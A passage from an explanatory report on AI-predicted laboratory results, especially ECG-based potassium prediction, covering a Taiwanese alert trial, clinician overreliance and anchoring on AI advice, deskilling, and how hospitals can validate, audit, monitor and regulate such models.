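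Kaur and colleagues report that 8.0% of patients in the alert group and 7.7% in the usual-care group received treatment for hyperkalemia, a difference that was not significant. Treatment for hypokalemia did not increase significantly either. But among patients the model correctly flagged as having hyperkalemia, 69.1% received treatment within three hours with the alert, compared with 41.6% without it. The hazard ratio was 2.23 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 3.46), so at any given moment, untreated patients in the alert group were starting treatment at about twice the rate of those in the usual-care group.

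#### Why the overall rate hardly changed

These results are compatible because the model correctly flagged very few patients. In the group's earlier study, 1.4% to 2.1% of visits involved hyperkalemia (a potassium of 5.5 mmol/L or more). If the rate in the trial was similar, about 105 to 158 of the roughly 7,500 patients in each arm had hyperkalemia. The model's sensitivity was 52.2%, so it would have flagged about 55 to 82 of them.

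Treating an extra 27.5% of those patients within three hours means treating 15 to 23 more people in that time. In a group of 7,500, that raises the overall treatment rate by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, about the difference the trial found. The small overall difference is therefore what we would expect if the alert worked well in the few patients it correctly identified.

The trial could not have reliably detected such a small difference. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from 0.6 points lower with the alert to 1.2 points higher. Detecting an increase of 0.3 points with 80% probability would require about 250,000 patients.

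The choice of outcome made a small effect even harder to detect. About 600 patients in the alert group received a "hyperkalemia treatment", probably several times the number who had hyperkalemia. The registry's list of treatments includes insulin, diuretics that act on the kidney, and drugs that also open the airways, so a patient treated for diabetes, heart failure or asthma could be counted. These treatments would have been about equally common in both groups and hidden a small effect.

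The result in correctly flagged patients is more persuasive than many subgroup findings because these are the patients the alert was meant to help. However, patients could be counted as correctly flagged only if they had a potassium test. If the alerts led doctors to test patients they would not otherwise have tested, the correctly flagged patients in the two groups may not have been fully comparable.

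It is also unclear whether the doctors were responding to the alert or to the laboratory result. The laboratory in the group's earlier study took about an hour to report potassium, so treatment within three hours could come before or after the result. Some doctors may have treated patients because of the alert itself, while others may have looked for the laboratory result sooner. Waiting for the result would be safer, and Kaur and colleagues say doctors should confirm the potassium level before treating it.

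#### False alarms and missed cases

The model's specificity was about 99%, so roughly 75 patients in the alert group would have had a false alarm for hyperkalemia. With 55 to 82 correct alarms, about half of all alarms would have been correct, consistent with the doctors' target of at least 40%. The share was much lower in most of the emergency-department studies of AI-ECG.

Because the doctors accepted at most 1.5 false alarms for each correct one, the model missed almost half of the patients with hyperkalemia and about two-thirds of those with hypokalemia (sensitivity 34.7%). That limit makes sense if they gave insulin immediately after an alert. If they only checked the blood result sooner, they could have accepted many more false alarms and found more cases.

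A false alarm could lead to unnecessary treatment that harms the patient, such as insulin, which can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Kaur and colleagues warn about unnecessary tests and treatment but give no figures for harm from false alarms in the trial. The overall treatment rates make widespread unnecessary treatment unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller problem. If doctors had treated half of the patients with a false alarm, the overall rate would have risen by only another 0.5 points, and the total increase would still be within the confidence interval.

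The registered secondary outcomes included cardiac arrest within three days and death within a year. The trial was too small to show whether earlier treatment affected them. Suppose 20% of 80 correctly flagged patients would normally die within a year, and the alert reduced this to 15%. That would be a major benefit, but the difference between 16 deaths and 12 could easily arise by chance.

More studies are planned or under way. Mayo Clinic's *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Detection of Hospitalized Dyskalemia* describes a study that uses AI analysis of ECGs to guide potassium monitoring in acutely ill inpatients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI-enabled ECG stratification and timing of potassium-lowering therapy in patients with hyperkalemia* describes a study that will examine when treatment started in about 5,000 emergency patients with a potassium level of at least 5.5.

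The study of treatment timing is not randomized, and two problems could make early treatment look less useful than it is. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, so those patients may do worse despite the faster treatment. The study also excludes patients who received no treatment within four hours of the blood draw. A patient who died after two hours while waiting for treatment would be left out, even though the delay may have contributed to the death. The researchers plan extra analyses to reduce such bias, but a larger randomized trial would show more reliably whether earlier treatment saves lives.

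## How clinicians respond to a predicted result

A prediction's effect on a patient depends on how the clinician responds to it. In the Taiwanese trial, almost a third of the patients whom the model correctly flagged as having hyperkalemia got no treatment for it within three hours, even with the alert in use.

A clinician who acts on a wrong prediction makes a commission error. For example, a doctor might give insulin because a model predicts a potassium of 6.4 mmol/L, when the patient's potassium is really 4.2. If the patient's potassium really is 6.4 but the doctor doesn't look for a problem because the model raised no alert, the doctor makes an omission error. Both errors can result from overreliance, which means following a model's output despite available evidence that should have raised doubt. Many researchers call this automation bias. Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake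 and ignore a correct output.

### A deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a model is wrong in a consistent way. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases, with X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease.

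In the study described in *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, each clinician judged two cases alone, three with the output of an ordinary model, and three with the output of a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. The other 231 saw only the model's rating.

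The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with the heatmap. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Heatmaps did not help clinicians offset this loss, even though the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density instead of the lungs.

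The loss from the biased model was about four times the gain from the ordinary one, so the gain and loss would cancel out if one case in five came from the biased model. No hospital would knowingly install such a model, but an ordinary model can be biased for a particular group of patients, as in the pulse oximeter example. The clinicians were also working from written cases, so they couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague, as they could have at the bedside.

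### Trials of faulty advice

Language models have since made it easy to test how clinicians respond to faulty advice on a wider range of problems. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

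Physicians offered error-free advice from ChatGPT averaged 84.9% on diagnosis, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases with flawed advice, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the advice had no effect on participants who didn't consult it, the loss among those who did was about 40 points on the flawed cases. Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none.

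Radiologists reading mammograms lost even more accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
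|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These experiments gave wrong advice in 30% to 50% of cases, not counting any initial phase meant to build trust. A good model is wrong much less often. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial, pathologists saw a real model's predictions, and 120 of 5,264 (2.3%) were wrong. The pathologists became less accurate after seeing the prediction in 32 cases, and in 12 of these they adopted the model's mistake. They were therefore misled by about one in ten of the wrong predictions. The total harm was small because the model was rarely wrong, and seeing the prediction improved the pathologists' accuracy more often than it reduced it.

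In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from a language model that cited medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

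Before finalizing each answer, physicians rated whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. In cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The ratings were not assigned at random, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. A physician who already finds the model's answer convincing may be more willing to see support for it in a source.

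### Why a number is hard to ignore

In most of these experiments, participants made a diagnosis. A predicted laboratory result is a number, and numbers can influence people through anchoring, the tendency to make estimates too close to a value they have already seen.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured anchoring in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

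One way to describe anchoring is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. In a statistical model based on the same idea, Rosbach and colleagues found a weight of 0.44 for the AI estimate and 0.55 for the expert's own earlier estimate.

Giving advice about half the weight can be reasonable, because averaging two independent, equally accurate estimates gives a smaller expected error than using either alone. The experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But they also moved toward the AI estimate when it was poor, though less strongly.

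The AI's effect on decisions was less favorable than its effect on the average error. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumor cells, so Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of that cutoff. With the AI, experts moved from the wrong side to the correct side in 29 of 560 assessments, but followed the AI from the correct side to the wrong side in 38 (7%). Some of these changes might have happened without the AI, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. No group repeated the task without AI, so it is unclear how many.

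#### Anchoring on a potassium prediction

Anchoring would make shrinkage toward the average more dangerous. Suppose a doctor has correctly guessed a potassium of 6.0 mmol/L from a patient's history and then sees a prediction of 4.85, the average for such patients in the worked example. With a weight of 0.45 on the prediction, the doctor's new estimate is

6.0 − 0.45 × (6.0 − 4.85) = 5.48

The doctor started with the right answer and has ended up just below the 5.5 cutoff for hyperkalemia.

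People also look less hard for other evidence once they have an answer. A predicted potassium of 4.5 could lead a doctor to stop considering hyperkalemia in a patient with muscle weakness and look for another cause. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to automated advice when it is difficult to check. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the image again, but a doctor who doubts a predicted potassium can check it reliably only with a blood test, which may take an hour or may be the test that the prediction was supposed to replace.

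Time pressure seems to strengthen anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts only ten seconds for half of the images. The experts gave the AI estimate a weight of 0.48 under the time limit and 0.41 without it. They did not follow the AI to the wrong side of the cutoff more often under the time limit, but when they followed it there, their average error was 28 points instead of 19. Emergency doctors are often short of time and are also the most likely to want a potassium prediction before the laboratory result arrives.

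#### Predictions that look like measurements

The doctor who first sees a prediction usually knows where it came from. If the software stores it among the laboratory results in the patient's record, the next doctor may not know. A potassium of 4.5 looks the same whether an analyzer or a model produced it, and the decimal place suggests more precision than the prediction has.

A wrong prediction can lead to further errors. Suppose a model predicts a potassium of 4.5 at noon for a patient whose actual level is 5.9, and the prediction appears on the same graph as the measured results. The evening doctor sees a steady line and cancels the next morning's test. If the laboratory still measures 5.9 the next day, a delta check that compares it with the stored 4.5 may delay the result.

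Calculated LDL cholesterol has the same problem, since a doctor who doesn't know the formula's weaknesses has little reason to doubt a falsely low value.

### When no alert comes

Omission errors are harder to study than commission errors because no alert appears on the screen. How much the absence of an alert should reassure a doctor depends on the model's sensitivity and the patient.

In the Taiwanese trial, the model detected 52% of hyperkalemia cases with a specificity of about 99%. For a patient with a 2% chance of hyperkalemia, the absence of an alert lowers the chance to about 1%. For a patient with kidney failure and a 30% chance, it is still 17%:

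(0.30 × 0.48) / (0.30 × 0.48 + 0.70 × 0.99) = 0.17

A doctor who takes the lack of an alert to mean that a patient is fine would therefore be making a serious mistake with the second patient. The software doesn't show the doctor either figure. Researchers could test whether the lack of an alert falsely reassured doctors by comparing how quickly patients whom the model missed received treatment in the alert group and in the usual-care group.

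### Correct advice that clinicians ignore

Clinicians also ignore a lot of good advice. For example, doctors dismissed most of NYU Langone's alerts about repeat blood counts and some of SmartAlert's, sometimes for good reasons.

Access to a good model may not help doctors who don't use it well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, report that access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' performance in that study. The model alone scored a median of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians using ordinary resources.

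Everett and colleagues then tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's and point out disagreements. In their trial, 70 physicians worked on the cases Goh and colleagues had used. They scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from the physicians' scores with its help.

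#### A safety net in Nairobi

The largest of these studies, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), tested a tool based on GPT-4o in 39,849 real patient visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by independent physicians who read the notes. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. Patients whose clinicians had the tool were slightly less likely to say afterward that they were not feeling better (3.8% compared with 4.3%), but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers work for Penda and for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

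An earlier version of Penda's tool gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not follow its advice even when it was correct. The later version checks every visit in the background. It shows a green mark for no concern, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red warning for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning before continuing.

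Penda found that when advice arrived after a clinician had explained the plan to the patient, the clinician was reluctant to take the plan back. Doctors could be similarly reluctant to act on a potassium prediction that arrives after they have sent the patient home.

#### Alert fatigue

Penda's developers also had to make red warnings rarer, because clinicians may start to ignore warnings that appear too often. This effect, called alert fatigue, can make a more sensitive alarm less useful than a less sensitive one. Suppose a hospital can set its potassium alarm in two ways, and doctors respond to a smaller share of alarms when most are false.

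| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperkalemia cases that trigger an alarm | 52% | 90% |
| Alarms that are right | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
| Alarms that doctors act on (assumed) | 90% | 40% |
| Hyperkalemia cases that doctors act on | 47% | 36% |

The loose setting detects far more cases, but doctors act on fewer of them. The response rates are invented, and a hospital would need to measure its own rates before choosing a setting. It could also avoid the problem by sending the less certain alarms to the laboratory, which could analyze those samples first without interrupting a doctor.

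### Loss of skill

A clinician who uses a model for months may also become worse at working without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call such a change in skill a skilling effect, which can be positive or negative. To measure it, researchers compare the decisions of people who have just lost access to a tool with those of people who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people, about half of them in medicine, and only 51 examined how behavior changes with repeated use.

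The best-known evidence for a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to detect growths. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether it was done with AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

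Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterward. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

#### Objections to the Polish result

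The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, the centers became much busier. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and 1,382 from after, counting those done with AI and leaving out the first 100 at each center. More rushed doctors may find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

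The later patients were also slightly younger and more often male, and they had different reasons for the procedure. In more than a third of both groups, the reason was unknown, which limits how well any analysis can adjust for it. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

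A later Norwegian study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they had AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, but they barely differed after adjustment.

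This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian study also lacked a comparison group without AI, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

Clinicians may also learn from a tool. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings. They may have become better at their work, or part of the fall may have come from learning to write notes that do not trigger a warning.

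### How far this applies to laboratory predictions

The SmartAlert and Taiwanese potassium alert trials tested predicted laboratory results directly, by randomly giving doctors a real model's output or withholding it. They measured doctors' overall response, but neither planted wrong predictions, so they provide little evidence of how often doctors follow a wrong prediction. The tumor-cell experiment is the closest comparison here for that question, because experts had a number in mind, saw a model's number and then gave a new one. However, tumor-cell estimates are much easier to check by eye than potassium predictions.

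Overreliance on a predicted result should do less harm than overreliance in diagnosis when the laboratory will report a measured result anyway. A doctor who wrongly believes a predicted potassium of 4.5 will usually see the measured value within an hour or so. The measured value can't prevent the error from causing harm if the doctor gives insulin before it arrives or cancels the test.

False alarms are a bigger problem for AI-ECG than for the models in most of these experiments. The dermatology model that Chanda and colleagues tested answered nearly nine in ten questions correctly. Physicians adopted its answer 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and abandoned their own answer 35% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Switching answers this way improved their accuracy because the model was usually right.

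The same habits could do harm with a potassium alarm. In the example from the first section, 27 alarms per 1,000 patients were right and 194 were wrong. Suppose doctors would not have treated any of these patients without the alarm. If they followed right and wrong alarms at the rates in the dermatology study, they would treat 17 patients who needed it and 69 who did not. Doctors would probably be more careful when giving a drug than when answering a quiz. The doctors in Taiwan avoided much of this problem by limiting false alarms in advance.

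Doctors detect few cases of abnormal potassium from heart tracings, so losing that skill is a smaller concern than losing the ability to recognize which patients need a blood test. Doctors could get out of practice at the latter if their hospital lets a model decide whom to test.

### Remedies

Explanations have a poor record of protecting clinicians from wrong advice. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps increased the good model's benefit by 1.5 points but did not protect clinicians from the biased one. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The additional gain with the heatmap was too small to be statistically convincing.

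Written explanations have not been more effective. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that when a model's answer was biased, physicians' own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the citations may even have made wrong answers more convincing.

Asking clinicians for their own estimate before showing them the prediction has better support, but the results are mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study of skin diagnosis led by Orson Xu of Columbia University. Its nearly 800 participants ranged from laypeople to primary care physicians. The physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own opinion.

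In Everett and colleagues' trial, however, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored an average of 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. The AI was usually right, so deferring to it usually helped. The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. It was partly repeating the physician's answer, which made it less useful as a second opinion. An AI-ECG model that never receives the doctor's guess would not have this problem.

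For potassium, a doctor could type in an expected value before the software shows the prediction. This would take a few seconds and make any disagreement obvious. The extra step makes little sense for an urgent alarm, which should appear at once.

Training alone does not fully protect clinicians from flawed advice. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when the advice was flawed. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The evidence is clearer that experience helps, although the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

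Showing the model's uncertainty is an obvious way to try to keep doctors from anchoring on a predicted number. Everett and colleagues recommend that AI systems share well-calibrated confidence with clinicians, and Xu argues that a health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. Neither study tested the effect of doing so. A range such as 3.8 to 5.2 mmol/L might anchor a doctor less than a single value of 4.5, but it could also falsely reassure them, because a 90% prediction interval can miss the true value for most patients with dangerous levels.

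## Testing, monitoring and regulating these models

A hospital can test a laboratory prediction model first on old records, then on current patients with the output hidden from their doctors, and finally with the doctors seeing the output. Each later stage can reveal faults that did not appear in the earlier ones.

### Tests on the hospital's own records

The easiest test is to compare the model with the last-value baseline. If copying the patient's last creatinine is more accurate than the model's prediction, as it was with the generative models tested in Boston, the hospital has little reason to keep testing the model. The hospital should also compare the model with the last value adjusted toward the average and, for repeat tests, with a fixed rule like NYU Langone's. These comparisons identify models that add nothing to what doctors already have. But a model can beat the baseline on average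 and still miss nearly every dangerous result, because those results are rare.

The hospital therefore needs to check results near the treatment cutoffs separately. For potassium, it could group patients by measured result (5.5 to 5.9 mmol/L, 6.0 to 6.4, and 6.5 or more) and count the missed cases in each group, meaning the patients the model would have cleared. It should then group the same patients by predicted result and calculate the average measured result in each group, so that doctors know what a given prediction usually means. Because its predictions shrink toward the average, a model can do well on the second check and still miss many patients with high potassium.

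Severe cases are scarce, which limits how precise this check can be. If a model detects 18 of 20 severe cases, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. To narrow that to about 5 points in either direction, the hospital needs

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 severe cases

If 1.5% of tested patients have a severe result, that means records from about 9,200 patients.

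Albert (2025), in *Working out AI validation and implementation*, reports that a committee of the College of American Pathologists is writing a guide for laboratories that use AI. Laboratories should rigorously validate a vendor's tool locally even if it has FDA approval, paying attention to its clinical impact, its biases and changes in the patient population. Local validation catches problems with the hospital's patients, equipment and units, but it misses errors in patients whom doctors never tested and can't show how the model will run on live data.

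### Silent mode

In silent mode, the software runs on live patient data but hides its output from clinicians. This catches faults that tests on old records can miss, such as missing data feeds and results that arrive later than the developers assumed. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 9:10. If the database files the result under 8:00, a test on old records may let the model use it for an 8:30 prediction, before anyone had it. In silent mode the result is absent at 8:30, so the model's measured accuracy falls to its real level.

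The hospital also learns how many alarms to expect. In the first section's example, the model produced 221 alarms per 1,000 patients. An emergency department with 200 patients a day would get 44 alarms a day, or about one every half hour, and might decide to raise the threshold before doctors see any alarms. If all 200 patients have a potassium test and 1.5% of the results are severe, the department would collect 138 severe cases in about 46 days.

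Running a model in silent mode can't show how doctors will respond to its predictions, because they don't see them. It also doesn't change which patients get tested, so predictions for untested patients still can't be checked against real results.

### A randomized rollout

The next step is to show the output to some clinicians and not others, chosen at random. This can show whether doctors ignore good predictions or follow wrong ones, and whether alerts take more time than they save. The hospital can randomize by patient, as in SmartAlert's pilot, but a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may start to treat the others differently too, which would make the alert look less effective than it is.

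Randomizing whole wards reduces this problem but requires more patients, because patients in one ward tend to resemble each other and have the same doctors. With m patients per ward,

effective number of patients = total / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation that is between wards. With 20 wards of 200 patients each and an ICC of 0.02, the 4,000 patients provide about as much information as 800 independent patients.

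A hospital that plans to give every ward the software can still randomize the order in which wards start using it, which is called a stepped-wedge design. The analysis has to account for anything else that changes over time, because more wards have the software later in the study. Whatever the design, a rollout of ordinary size will miss rare harms, gradual loss of skill and problems that begin after it ends.

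### Audit testing

When doctors skip tests because a model predicts normal results, they have no test results that would reveal its mistakes. Audit testing finds some of these mistakes by still testing a random share of the patients whose tests would be skipped. Corbin and colleagues similarly proposed withholding some alerts at random.

#### How many tests an audit needs

Suppose that a fraction p of the spared patients have an abnormal result. The chance of finding none in n random audit tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when p is 1%:

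0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The hospital therefore needs 299 tests with no abnormal results. Dividing 3 by the limit gives approximately this number. If the audit finds any abnormal results, the hospital needs more tests to support the same conclusion.

| Rate to rule out | Tests if none is abnormal | If one is | If two are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
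| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

If the model would spare 100 patients a day and the hospital audits 5% of them, 299 tests take 60 days.

Allowing no abnormal results makes the 299-test audit so strict that a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. A hospital might prefer to run 628 tests and allow up to two abnormal results. It should choose the number of tests in advance, because adding more after each failure would give a bad model several chances to pass.

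A rate of 1% also means 1% of the patients who were spared a test, not 1% of all abnormal results. At that rate, a hospital that skips 40,000 tests a year misses 400 abnormal results. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious those results are, so the audit should count a potassium of 5.2 mmol/L separately from one of 6.5 mmol/L.

Small groups of patients need their own audits. If 15 of the 299 patients are on dialysis and none has an abnormal result, the hospital can rule out only a rate of abnormal results above 18% in dialysis patients.

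To audit a model that spares patients a test, a hospital must choose some of those patients at random and actually test them. If doctors can cancel an audit test when a patient looks well, the sample is no longer random. The results are also useful for retraining, because the hospital would otherwise have no new data on these patients. The audit does not cover people for whom nobody would have ordered a test, so a model used to find unsuspected hyperkalemia needs a separate sample of them.

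### Monitoring after the launch

#### Recalibration

If a model still ranks patients well but its probabilities have become too high or too low, the hospital can correct the probabilities without retraining the model. The usual method fits two numbers, a and b, to recent results:

log odds (corrected) = a + b × log odds (original)

The number a moves all the predictions up or down, and b spreads them out or pulls them together. With b fixed at 1, the method multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, as in the earlier correction for a hospital where hyperkalemia is rarer. For a model that predicts the potassium value, the hospital can correct the predictions by fitting a line that relates them to the measured results. If a new analyzer reads 0.2 mmol/L higher than the old one, for example, the correction would add 0.2 to each prediction.

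Recalibration leaves the ranking of patients unchanged (as long as b is positive), so it can't fix a model that no longer distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones. It also requires results from a representative group of patients. If doctors have acted on the predictions and changed the results, recalibrating to those results can make high-risk patients look safe.

#### Drift alarms

Monitoring a model's inputs and outputs is the fastest way to detect drift, because these are available before any laboratory result. Suppose a model makes predictions for 500 patients a day and normally flags 4% of them, or 20. If patients are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 4.4. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the mean would go off at 34 or more flagged patients. It might detect a broken data feed, a change of units or an epidemic within a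 day.

Such a limit gives a false alarm on about one day in 370 if the daily counts follow a bell curve. A hospital that monitors 100 inputs this way would get a false alarm about every four days, and the staff might learn to ignore the alarms. Fewer charts with wider limits may work better.

Monitoring only a model's inputs and predictions misses changes in the relationship between the inputs and the measured result. For example, if a new potassium analyzer gives different readings from the old one, a model that predicts potassium from ECGs would keep making the same predictions, because the ECGs haven't changed. Comparing predictions with measured results would reveal the change quickly. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 mmol/L, the average error in 50 pairs has a standard error of 0.06 mmol/L, so a sudden shift of 0.2 mmol/L would be noticeable. But changes in who gets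 tested can also shift the average error, and if the hospital skips many tests, only the audit sample is dependable.

#### Switching the model off

The University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in 2020 after nurses complained. A hospital can instead decide before launching a model which problems will require stopping it and who has the authority to do so. The rule could require stopping the model immediately if a data feed is missing or an assay changes without notice. For problems that develop more slowly, the rule can be based on the audit's results.

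Suppose a hospital audits 299 spared patients every three months and switches the model off if five or more have an abnormal result. If the true rate of abnormal results among spared patients is 0.5%, the hospital would switch the model off by mistake after about 2% of audits. If the rate rose to 3%, it would switch the model off after a single audit about 94% of the time. At 1%, twice the usual level, it would do so only 18% of the time, so the hospital should also add up the results of successive audits.

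If a hospital switches off a model that spares tests, its laboratory needs enough staff and supplies to resume them. The hospital should also find the patients whose tests doctors recently skipped and decide who needs one now. After a repair, the hospital can return the model to silent mode before doctors see its output again.

### Marking predicted results in the record

A predicted potassium of 4.5 should look different from a measured one. Its name in the record should include the word "predicted", because a color or symbol may disappear when the hospital sends the record elsewhere. The entry should also give the time, the model version, a range of likely values and any important missing inputs. Once a measured result arrives, the entry could disappear from the main screen but stay in the log for later checks.

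Hospitals should store predictions under their own code, apart from the laboratory's results. Otherwise delta checks, risk scores and later models could treat a prediction as a measurement. Separate storage prevents this only if the programs that read the record use the code to tell the two apart.

Doctors should confirm a predicted abnormality by measurement before they treat it, ideally with a bedside analyzer that takes minutes. An exception is a patient whose heart tracing already shows life-threatening changes, whom doctors would treat without waiting even without the prediction. Confirmation protects patients from false alarms but not from abnormalities the model misses, so the hospital also needs audits.

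### When US law treats the software as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The agency's current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document that it issued on January 6 and reissued with a small correction on January 29. The exclusion applies only if the software meets all four of these criteria:

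1. It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

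An AI model that estimates blood potassium from an electrocardiogram (ECG) fails the first criterion for exemption from device regulation because it analyzes a heart tracing. The FDA also treats software as a device if it makes recommendations to patients or caregivers rather than professionals, so a watch app that warned its wearer about their potassium level would count as a device.

Models that use only the patient's record are harder to classify. The guidance lists a potassium of 4.0 mmol/L in an electronic record as medical information, which software may analyze without becoming a device. Its examples of exempt software also include software that alerts a professional to redundant test orders and advises stopping them, if the professional can review the basis for the advice. NYU Langone's fixed rule seems to fit this description well. SmartAlert fits it less clearly, because its model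 predicts that a future result will be stable, and a test that is probably unnecessary is not quite the same as a redundant one.

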